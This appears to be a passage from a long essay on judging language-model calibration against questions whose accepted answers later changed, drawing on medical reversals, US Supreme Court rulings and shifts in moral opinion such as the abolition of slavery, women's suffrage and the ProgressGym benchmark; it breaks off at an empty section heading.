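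Besold and colleagues could measure recall, the share of newly published relationships that the system had predicted. They call precision, the share of its predictions that are true, "fundamentally ill-defined" because a prediction that no paper has confirmed may still be true. Laboratory tests do not always settle whether a prediction is true either. Biologists tested three of the system's predictions about ageing and confirmed two. The third experiment found no effect, which Besold and colleagues treat as a failure to support the prediction under that particular design.

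Calibration has the same problem. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 claims, and ten years later researchers have confirmed 50, refuted ten and never tested the other 40. The true share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the model might be badly overconfident, well calibrated or somewhat underconfident. Counting the untested claims as false gives 50%. Leaving them out gives 83%, but researchers tend to test the claims they find promising, so the tested ones are probably not typical.

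This would have affected Mao's ten questions. Five of their premises were still plausible but untested by 2026, so a model that had given each premise a probability could have been scored on only the other five.

Hakken gives each prediction a confidence score, which Besold and colleagues calibrate on validation data. In their benchmarks, they drew this data from pairs of concepts that had become linked after the cutoff. The calibrated score therefore estimates how likely a particular relationship is, given that the two concepts are related. Most pairs that nobody has linked may not be related at all, and for them the score could be much too high.

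## Medical practices that were accepted and then reversed

Doctors sometimes run large trials of treatments they already use, and these trials show how often an answer that looked settled was wrong. A medical reversal happens when a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment, finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one.

### How often trials overturn an accepted practice

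In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. They sorted the articles by whether they tested a new or an existing practice and by whether the result favoured it. According to a trade-press summary, HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*, 363 articles tested an existing practice, of which 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

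Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017. Of these, 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested established practices. The established practice did no better in 415 of the 1,644. Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped 19 of these because a systematic review, which combines the available studies on a question, contradicted the trial. A third survey, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, covered cancer journals.

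| Survey | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These shares probably overstate how often accepted medicine is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results, as Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge. They also counted a practice as "established" if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials, which is a weaker standard than "settled". Their list includes fitness trackers for weight loss, which were popular, although doctors had never generally agreed that they worked.

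Some of the 396 reversals on the 2019 list are uncertain too. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no systematic review. One listed reversal is breast-cancer screening for women in their forties. In a trial of about 161,000 women, the risk of dying from breast cancer was 17% lower in the group invited to yearly mammograms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, which is weak evidence that screening doesn't work. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on screening, began recommending mammograms every two years from the age of 40. A tester who had used the 2019 list as an answer key would have marked as false a claim that the Task Force now accepts.

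### Compression stockings after a stroke

Patients who cannot move after a stroke often develop blood clots in their leg veins. Tight stockings are supposed to prevent these clots by keeping the blood moving. According to Herrera-Perez and colleagues, doctors used the stockings as early as the 1930s, and their use became widespread after a trial published in 2000. National stroke guidelines recommended them, although few trials had studied patients who had just had a stroke.

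In 2009 the CLOTS 1 trial compared 1,265 stroke patients who wore thigh-length stockings with 1,262 who did not. Clots developed in 126 patients with stockings (10.0%) and 133 without (10.5%). The difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9 points in favour of the stockings to 1.8 points against. Adverse events affected 64 patients with stockings and 16 without. A small benefit remains possible, but the trial gave no good reason to keep using the stockings.

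Suppose a model with a 2005 cutoff gives an 85% probability that thigh-length stockings reduce clots after a stroke. If the tester marks this against the guidelines in force before the trial, the Brier score is (0.85 − 1)², or 0.02. The same answer marked against the trial's result scores 0.85², or 0.72.

### Language models on answers that changed

The stockings are a single case, but researchers have built larger sets of medical questions whose accepted answers changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them. A language model turned each review into a question and labelled the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once. The verdict changed for 512 of these, and two people checked the labels for all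 512.

Of these changes, 115 were reversals between "supported" and "refuted", which is 7.5% of the 1,535 questions. Most of the changes involved "not enough information" instead, with 237 questions moving from that verdict to a definite one and 160 moving the other way.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 questions without showing them any reviews. The models gave the old verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Guessing among three verdicts would give the old one 33% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models remember outdated findings. Better evidence comes from the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, in which the older reviews appear more often than the newer ones.

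Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, an old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15% and either of the two wrong answers only 3%. A model guessing at random would choose one of the wrong answers twice as often as the old recommendation, so GPT-5 was probably remembering outdated guidance.

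When asked what a guideline had said in an earlier year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. A tester who asks a modern model to answer like a doctor in 2005 therefore cannot assume that its answers will reflect what doctors believed then. Accuracy on current guidance declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop as a sign of leakage in forecasting, so their test may not work well on guidelines.

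Models can still get a revised recommendation wrong when they are given the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but gave a complete version of the new advice in only 77.9%. Models often left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was, and partly right answers are hard to score as true or false. Guidelines also change mostly by amendment. Of the 1,709 changes in the study, 541 added a recommendation, while only 73 replaced one and 75 removed one. A tester who wants a yes-or-no outcome should choose claims that a later finding could show to be plainly false.

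These three studies scored answers rather than probabilities. The closest evidence on confidence is *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Sixteen gave usable answers. The median model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its grades had almost no correlation with the official ones.

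The official grades are questionable. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automated database of trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded these by ranking their automated quality scores within the database. A one-sentence claim doesn't show how well the trial behind it was run, so the result from models that see only the claim is weak evidence about how models judge famous treatments. But the collection also includes 395 practices from Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list, each with the evidence grade it appeared to have before the reversal. Researchers could use these to check whether models are as confident in practices that failed as in those that held up.

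### What wrong labels do to a calibration score

Suppose a share e of the labels in an answer key is wrong, and the errors are random. A claim to which a perfectly calibrated model gives probability p matches the key in two cases. Either the claim is true and the label is right, or the claim is false and the label is wrong. The share of matches is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p − e(2p − 1)

If 10% of the labels in the answer key are wrong, claims that a perfectly calibrated model makes with 95% confidence will match the key only 86% of the time. The table shows how often such a model would appear to be right. The last column uses 24%, the reversal rate from the three-journal survey, as a pessimistic case.

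| Stated confidence | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 24% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| 95% | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 75% |

Wrong labels do no damage at 50% confidence and the most damage near 100%, so they can make a good model look overconfident about the claims it is surest of, just as a truly overconfident model would. A tester who knows e, the share of labels that are wrong, can correct for this. If a share q of the claims matches the key, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e), so a match rate of 86% with 10% of labels wrong corresponds to (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 95%. To estimate e, the tester can have experts check a sample of the labels. Vladika and colleagues had two people check 100 labels from their full set of 16,501 questions, and they judged 92 correct. With a sample that small, the real error rate could be anywhere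 from about 4% to 15%. Checkers who read only the review can find labels that misreport it, but they can't tell whether the review itself is wrong.

Random label errors also change which answer earns the best score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best by stating the probability that a claim is labeled true. If 10% of labels are wrong, that probability is 86% for a claim that deserves 95% confidence. A model trained on a noisy historical key, as Evans proposed, would learn to be less confident than the evidence justifies.

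### When the model and the key share a mistake

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of errors in the answer key. In medicine the two are often related, because guideline writers and language models rely on the same literature.

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 100 claims. The model and the answer key are both right on 80 of them. Both are wrong on 15 because the studies behind those claims were misleading. On the last five, the key is right and the model is wrong. The model matches the key on 95 claims and looks perfectly calibrated, but it is right on only 80. If the same 15% of wrong labels had been random, even a model that was right on 95% of the claims would have matched the key on only about 82%.

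Trials of established practices can reveal mistakes in the medical literature that checking labels against that literature would miss. A tester could take a model whose training data predates such a trial, ask how likely it is that the practice beats the lesser alternative, and score the answer against the trial's result instead of the guidelines. The test should use all 1,644 trials of established practices except those with unclear results, because a test limited to the 396 reversals would reward a model that doubted every treatment.

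Later trials are less often available to test theories, and legal and moral questions have no equivalent of such trials, though courts overrule their own decisions and moral opinion sometimes reverses.

### Laudan's list of discarded theories

Many philosophers of science argue that a theory's success is a good reason to believe it is at least roughly true, since success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of once-successful theories that described things that do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid supposed to carry heat, and the ether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. He claimed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms we now think do not. Others have extended this into the pessimistic induction,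 which holds that since most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too.

If that were right, answer keys based on accepted theories would be full of errors. Laudan's examples do show that success does not guarantee truth. But he chose them for that purpose, so we can't use them to estimate what share of successful theories fail, which we would need to estimate e.

Moti Mizrahi (2013), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, argued that a few chosen examples are not a fair sample. When he drew theories at random, most were still accepted. Random sampling is the right way to estimate a rate, but the result depends on the list sampled. Modern reference books give more space to theories that survived, so drawing from them would make science look too reliable. A tester should draw from a list compiled at the earlier date, such as the contents of a 1930 textbook or journal, and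 follow up every item.

Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy*, pointed out that the share of successful theories that turn out false also depends on how many theories were true to begin with. Suppose 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones are successful. If only five of 100 theories in a young field are true, about 4.5 true ones and 9.5 false ones will succeed, so about two-thirds of the successful theories are false. If 50 are true, only 10% of the successful ones are false. Success is equally good evidence in both fields, but accepted answers are far less reliable in the young one. A tester should therefore estimate the label-error rate separately for each field and period, because the average over all of medicine may be a poor guide to a single field such as nutrition.

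### Vickers's criteria for science that will last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers argues that we can identify many scientific claims that will never be overturned. His two main requirements are that at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to state the claim as an established fact, without hedging, and that their community is large, international and diverse, which makes a shared prejudice less likely to go unchallenged. By this standard, the rejection of continental drift was not settled science in 1930, because geologists in different countries disagreed about it. Most of the reversed medical practices would probably fail it too. Doctors used them and guidelines recommended some of them, but that doesn't mean nearly all specialists would have called their benefit an established fact.

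The proposal's main weakness is that nobody can yet check it over the long term. Communities as large and international as he requires mostly formed in the last century, so their consensus has had little time to fail. Historical opinion is also hard to measure, since surveys of scientists are rare even now.

The criteria are still useful for choosing labels if the tester applies them to the right date. A test question must have been in dispute at the model's cutoff, so it will fail Vickers's standard at that date, but its answer should meet the standard today. "Smoking causes lung cancer" passes both conditions for a 1950 cutoff. "Mammograms from the age of 40 reduce deaths from breast cancer" does not, because specialists still disagree about it. This rule should keep the number of wrong labels small, including those where the model and the answer key are both wrong, but it will exclude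 many questions. Small technical disputes rarely involve a large community whose opinion is known. For those, it would be better to keep the questions, estimate e from a sample and correct the scores with the formula.

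## Legal questions later decided by the US Supreme Court

Legal disputes often end on a particular day, which scientific disputes rarely do. A case that reaches the US Supreme Court already has a written decision from a lower court. Both sides file briefs, and the Court publishes a transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. Weeks or months later, the Court issues a ruling that affirms or reverses the decision. A tester can give a model the same documents, ask for a probability, and score it against the ruling without having to judge when the dispute ended.

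Dates still need care because a case passes through several courts, each of which publishes documents. In an example from Zhang and Stadie, a model had to predict the outcome of a disability claim, *Luther v. Berryhill*, using only information from before 4 June 2018. Half of the six pieces of evidence it offered had later dates, including an appeals ruling from August and a petition to the Supreme Court from October. Claims with late dates break the rule, but they do not prove that the model remembered anything. Here, it described the late rulings as going against the claimant, who in fact won, so it may have invented them.

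### Splits between appeals courts

The United States has 13 federal appeals courts, 12 of which each cover one region. Judges in one region need not follow the rulings of another, so two courts can read the same law in opposite ways, which lawyers call a circuit split. Splits give testers a ready list of contested questions, and testers don't have to decide whether each question was really open, because at least two groups of judges have disagreed about it in writing. Resolving splits is also one of the Supreme Court's main reasons for taking a case.

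One split concerned the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work "because of sex". Until 2017, every appeals court that had ruled on the question said that the Act did not protect gay employees. Then the court in Chicago said that it did, and others followed. In June 2020, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Act protects gay and transgender employees. That ruling decided three cases, reversing one lower court and affirming the other two. To test a model on the law, a tester should therefore ask about the law itself, because whether the Court affirms or reverses depends on which case it took.

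A model can also guess some outcomes from the fact that the Court took the case. The Court receives between 7,000 and 8,000 cases each year and reviews only about 80, according to *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025). The justices tend to pick decisions they think are wrong. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that someone who always bets on the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn the decision below, is right nearly 68% of the time. A model that knows which side of a split the Court took its case from can therefore do well without reading a brief. To avoid this, the tester can word the question as it stood before the Court agreed to hear the case. The test still has to leave out splits that the Court never takes up, because they have no ruling to score against.

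### Predictions from statistical models and experts

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) ran the longest backtest of Supreme Court predictions in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*. Their model predicted about 28,000 case outcomes and more than 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of simple questions about a case, such as which court it came from. They predicted each term with a model trained only on earlier terms.

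The model got 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes right. Katz and colleagues' main baseline, which predicts whatever outcome was most common over the previous ten terms, got 67.5% and 66.2%. The model's gain on cases is under three percentage points, although the ten-term window was chosen with hindsight, which helped the baseline. The window has to move because the Court reversed about 40% of cases over the whole period but 63% over the last 35 terms. Since John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the model has become less accurate relative to both the ten-term baseline and the rule "always reverse".

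Some of the model's inputs may also contain hints about the outcome. One is the time between the argument and the decision, since the fastest decisions are usually unanimous. Katz and colleagues correctly reply that a forecaster could update this figure daily while waiting, but its final value is only known on the day of the ruling. Legal experts also code the database behind the model after each case ends, as *The Judge Variable* notes, so they know the result when they classify the issue.

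An earlier project avoided this second problem by classifying cases in advance, from the petitioner's brief. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a contest between a statistical model and legal experts to predict decisions in the term that began in October 2002. The model used six facts about each case, including the type of petitioner, the region the case came from and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. It was trained on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. The 83 experts were law professors and appellate lawyers, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice. Each predicted cases in their own field before oral argument and could use any information they liked.

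The model correctly predicted 75.0% of the 68 case outcomes and the experts 59.1%, which is lower than the usual accuracy of always predicting that the petitioner will win. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9% correct against the model's 66.7%. They were weakest at predicting Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases. They did better than the model on technical questions about the powers of courts. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

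The contest covered one term, and a bug in the researchers' code meant they had to correct the forecasts they first posted online. They also left out eight of the 76 argued cases because the Court dismissed three, the justices divided evenly on two, and the results of the other three could not be coded as a plain "affirm" or "reverse".

### Language models on cases after their cutoffs

The experts in 2002 gave verdicts without probabilities, so the contest could not measure calibration. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) measured it for an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, after training the model further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The test cases came from the term that began in October 2024. Llama 3.1's original training data ends in December 2023, so it could not have included the rulings. Stiglitz used other language models to extract the model's inputs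 from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument. Those models may have had later cutoffs, so information about the rulings could have leaked into the inputs.

| Forecaster | Cases | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' model, 1816–2015 | about 28,000 | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most common outcome of the previous ten terms | about 28,000 | 67.5% | 66.2% |
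| Six-fact model, 2002 term | 68 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Legal experts, 2002 term | 68 | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| Stiglitz's model, 2024 term | 56 | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 56 | 71% | 70% |
| Always "reverse", 2024 term | 56 | 73% | 65% |

The crowd on a public forecasting website correctly predicted 76% of the 2024 term's cases and about 80% of the justices' votes. Its members could read the news and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to answer as soon as the argument ended. The model got 46 of 56 cases right (82%), five more than it would have by always predicting a reversal. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

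The model's Brier score was 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. Stiglitz compares the first figure with the 0.35 that a forecaster certain of reversal every time would score, which is an easy baseline to beat. The model also beats a forecaster who always gives the actual reversal rate as the probability, but by a smaller margin. That forecaster would score 0.23 on votes, 65% of which were for reversal, and 0.20 on cases, 73% of which were reversed.

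The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058 on votes and 0.09 on cases, with the cases sorted into only three groups. A perfectly calibrated model would typically get about 0.07 on 56 cases by chance, so 0.09 is not evidence of poor calibration, but the test could not have detected a moderate problem. The 501 votes are a larger sample, but votes in the same case depend on each other. The model may have been slightly underconfident, since its average probability of reversal was 65% and the Court reversed 73% of the cases. It was also right every time it was at least 75% confident.

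Models without this special training may state their confidence much less reliably. In a pilot test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was asked to pick the correct legal holding, the rule a court laid down in a case, from a list. When the researchers left no correct holding on the list, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models. Holdings are easier to look up than future rulings, so these results suggest that a high stated confidence about an undecided case would deserve little trust.

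*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, after all four models had been released. It found that the usual measures overstated the models' skill, because much of their accuracy on individual votes came from knowing which justices are liberal and which are conservative. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

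Lower courts would provide many more cases than the Supreme Court's few dozen a year. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports that a model could forecast a small set of civil suits with near certainty, but was right about half the time when its probabilities were in the middle of its range. Many civil suits are also settled without a court deciding who was right.

### Predicting the Court and judging the law

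A forecaster can predict a court's decision without knowing which side has the better legal argument. The six-fact model of 2002 used no precedents and no legal text. Stiglitz's model predicted 82% of cases correctly, but 71% when he retrained it without the oral arguments, slightly below the accuracy of always predicting that the Court will reverse. The retrained model still had the legal arguments in the briefs, so most of the original model's advantage came from the justices' behaviour at the hearing. That behaviour helps predict votes, but a justice who asks hostile questions may be wrong about the law.

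A model asked which reading of the law is correct may also give an answer that reflects a political leaning. If the Court leans the other way, the model will look badly calibrated for that reason alone. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, told dozens of models to act as a Supreme Court judge and rule on cases decided between 2006 and 2026, then placed the models on the same ideological scale as the justices. Every model came out to the left of Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, who were near the centre of the Court. The models had probably read about many of these cases, but they do not seem to have simply repeated the outcomes, since that should have put them close to the centre. The study did not test forecasting, and the models' positions depend on the role in the prompt.

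For each dispute, the tester should therefore ask the AI how likely the Court is to rule a certain way and, separately, how likely that reading of the law is to be correct. The ruling settles the first question, but whether it also settles the second depends on whether the Court can be wrong about the law.

### What a ruling proves

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant nothing more than prophecies of what courts will do. If he was right, asking what the law is amounts to asking what a court will decide, and every ruling gives the correct answer. Most legal philosophers reject this view, partly because judges cannot decide a case by predicting their own decision.

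The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it may not clearly cover or exclude roller skates. Hart thought existing law does not settle such cases, so the judge has to choose and thereby makes new law. He still thought a court could get the law wrong, and compared it to the official scorer of a game, whose decision is final but who can misapply the scoring rule.

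The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about hard cases, arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules. In an 1889 New York case, a young man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills did not forbid it, but the court refused, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who could find the interpretation that best fits and justifies the whole body of law. On his view, that interpretation is the right answer even when competent lawyers disagree and nobody can prove it.

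Suppose that in 2016 a model gave an 80% probability that the Civil Rights Act protected gay employees. On Dworkin's view, the claim was already true or false. The 2020 ruling is good evidence that it was true, but the six justices in the majority could have been mistaken, so the ruling is a label with some chance of error, like a medical guideline. On Hart's view, if the Act was unclear on this point, the claim was neither true nor false until the ruling made it true, so the 80% can only be scored as a forecast of what the Court would do. In that case, a model with perfect legal judgement would have replied that the law did not yet settle the question, but a backtest cannot give credit for that answer.

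Stiglitz suggests that the law may have open texture in areas where his model predicts poorly. The model got only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases right, compared with 11 of 12 on judicial power. But he notes that the model might be weaker in some areas, or that criminal defendants may pursue more doubtful claims because they have more to lose. The law may also have been unclear in cases where it predicted well. The model correctly predicted 86% of the votes in cases decided 6–3, where the justices often divide along ideological lines, which makes their votes easy to predict.

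### Precedents that the Court overruled

The Court sometimes rejects its earlier rulings. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), it ruled seven to one that Louisiana could require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it ruled unanimously that segregated public schools violate the Constitution, and it soon applied this to buses and other public facilities. Suppose a model with an 1895 cutoff gave an 80% probability that the Constitution allowed segregated carriages. Its Brier score would be 0.04 if judged by *Plessy*, but 0.64 if judged by the law since the 1950s.

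A model is also likely to share this kind of mistake with the answer key. American legal writing of the 1890s came largely from people who held the same assumptions about race as the justices, so a model trained on it would probably have agreed with *Plessy* and looked well calibrated for nearly 60 years.

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court ruled that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), it kept the core of that right by five votes to four but gave states more room to regulate. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it overruled both decisions, again by five votes to four. A tester might ask whether the Constitution protects a right to end a pregnancy before the fetus could survive outside the womb. The correct answer was "yes" in 1995 and "no" in 2023, although the relevant text of the Constitution was the same in both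 years.

The main change between 1992 and 2022 was in who sat on the Court. When Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October 2020, forecasters should have sharply raised their probability that the Court would overrule *Roe*, even though her appointment gave no reason to reassess the legal arguments.

On Dworkin's view, *Casey* and *Dobbs* can't both be right about what the Constitution protects. On Hart's view, the text may have been unclear and the Court may have made law each time. The justices usually talk like Dworkin when they overrule a case. The majority in *Dobbs* called *Roe* wrong from the start, and the lead opinion in *Casey* said the same of *Plessy*. Judges have a reason to talk this way whichever philosopher is right, because admitting that they make law would invite the objection that nobody elected them.

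The rate at which the Court overrules its own decisions gives a rough lower limit on the error rate of the labels. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) cites a Congress.gov table of overruled decisions with more than 200 entries, under 1% of the roughly 28,000 cases that Katz and colleagues studied. The real error rate on contested questions is probably higher, because the Court seldom reconsiders a decision and many disputed rulings survive because later justices prefer stability to correcting them. The label-error formula from the section on medicine would also undercorrect here, because it assumes that the errors are random.

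A question about a future ruling needs a date. "Will the Court overrule *Roe*?" has no fixed answer, since someone who said "yes" in 1991 was wrong in 1992 and right in 2022. Adding "by the end of 2022" gives it one. The tester must also set the model's cutoff well before the ruling. Politico published a leaked draft of the *Dobbs* opinion on 2 May 2022, seven weeks before the Court issued it, so training data running up to the day before the ruling would include the answer. *CaseFacts* (2026) could be a starting point for a set of such questions. It contains legal claims generated from summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases, and marks those that rest on precedents the Court has since overruled.

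A dated question tests only whether a model can forecast the Court. Splits among lower courts that the justices resolved unanimously are a better test of its legal judgement. The split shows that the question was open, and agreement among justices who usually disagree with one another makes a purely political result less likely. The Court decided 23 cases unanimously in its 2024 term, so a decade would provide perhaps 200, of which only some resolved a split. Unanimity doesn't guarantee that a ruling is correct. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), all nine justices upheld a law that punished adultery more severely when one partner was Black and the other white, and the Court did not abandon that ruling until 1964.

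## Moral questions on which opinion later changed

Moral disputes, unlike court cases, do not end on a particular day. Laws change on known dates, but opinion can shift decades before or after the law, and at different times in different countries. Slavery and votes for women suit a moral backtest because people once argued bitterly over both, and almost nobody today defends slavery or wants to take the vote away from women.

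### Slavery

In 1700 Samuel Sewall, a Massachusetts judge, published *The Selling of Joseph*, a pamphlet against slavery. He argued that all people descend from Adam and so have an equal right to liberty. John Saffin, a merchant who owned slaves, replied in print the next year that Abraham had owned slaves and that God meant some people to rule and others to serve. Later defenders of slavery said that abolition would ruin the colonies, that Africans were inferior, or that factory workers lived worse than slaves. Abolitionists replied with evidence of what slavery was like, including the 1789 autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave.

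Opinion in Parliament moved quickly once the British campaign against the slave trade began. The House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against ending the trade in 1791, and 283 to 16 in favor of ending it in 1807. Parliament abolished slavery itself in most of the empire with an act of 1833. The United States abolished it in 1865 and Brazil in 1888.

A model with a 1780 cutoff could have been trained on 80 years of printed argument for and against slavery. Its training data would include almost nothing by enslaved people, so it would mostly lack the views of those with the most at stake.

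No English-language model of a useful size seems to have a training cutoff as early as 1780. The vintage models that Luo and colleagues compared have cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, after slavery had ended in the United States and the British colonies. Their own corpus begins in 1700, but most of its text dates from 1800 to 1900, so a model with a 1780 cutoff would have little text to train on.

### Votes for women

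Women's suffrage is a more practical test question, because its outcome was still uncertain in most countries in 1913, when TypewriterLM's training text ends.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1790 | The French philosopher Condorcet argues that women should have full rights of citizenship |
| 1869 | John Stuart Mill publishes *The Subjection of Women* |
| 1893 | New Zealand gives women the vote |
| 1918 | Britain gives the vote to most women over 30, and extends it to women on the same terms as men in 1928 |
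| 1920 | The Nineteenth Amendment bars US states from denying the vote because of sex |
| 1944 | France gives women the vote |
| 1959 | Swiss men reject women's suffrage in a referendum, with about 67% against |
| 1971 | Swiss men accept it, with about 66% in favour |

Supporters of women's suffrage argued that women paid taxes and obeyed laws they had no part in making. Opponents replied that a husband already voted on behalf of his household, that politics would damage family life, and that laws depend on physical force, which only men could supply. Some opponents were women. In 1889 the novelist Mary Ward and about 100 others signed a public appeal against suffrage.

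The date of a legal resolution can depend on chance. By August 1920, according to Quartz's *An anti-suffrage poster from 1920 epitomizes today's fears about women's progress*, 35 of the 36 states needed had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, and both sides were lobbying legislators in Tennessee. Tennessee ratified it after one legislator, Harry Burn, changed sides. If Burn had voted the other way, a forecaster who expected American women to win the vote by 1925 could have lost points despite being right about the direction of opinion.

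A tester also has to choose which country's opinion to use. Someone who wrote an answer key in Switzerland in 1960 could have cited a recent national referendum as evidence that women should not be allowed to vote.

TypewriterLM probably learned from both sides of the dispute, since its corpus includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates. It also had access to news from New Zealand and other places where women already voted, so it could have forecast the outcome by extending the trend, without judging any argument. A more basic problem is that it recalls its training data poorly.

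### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to test models on changing moral opinion, in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral mistakes, and wanted methods that learn from past moral change, such as the abolition of slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and made 18 historical models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its century.

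To compare the values of two models, Qiu and colleagues asked them 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews. One asks whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy. The answers give each model 19 scores, for matters such as not deceiving people or loyalty to a group. The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists of scores:

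similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₉b₁₉) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's scores. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1.

ProgressGym has three tasks, each of which moves through history one century at a time:

- **Follow:** researchers train an AI model on the preferences of each century's historical model, then measure how close its values are to that century's. The maximum score is 8.
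- **Predict:** the training is the same, but the score measures how close the AI's values are to those of later centuries. The maximum is 45.
- **Coevolve:** the AI's answers also help train the simulated people. The score measures how close those people's values come to the ones that later centuries actually held, again out of 45.

Qiu and colleagues compared copying the current century's preferences with extrapolating from past ones. If people preferred answer A in one century and answer B in the next, a straight line through the two points predicts an even stronger preference for B in the century after. A more complex version fits a curve to preferences from three centuries. The table shows each approach's best result under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of training a model on choices between pairs of answers.

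| Approach | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extend a straight line | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extend a curve | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Copying the present did better than extrapolation even at predicting the future. Under another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, extrapolating along the curve beat copying at prediction by 29.5 to 23.3. But that method often damaged the models so badly that they could no longer answer, which counted as zero. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

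High scores on these tasks are also easy to get. If one model scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two values and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, they have opposite priorities, but their similarity is still 0.9 / 1.06, or 0.85. ProgressGym does not test calibration, because its scores measure how closely two sets of values resemble each other and the models were not asked for probabilities.

### The modern model underneath

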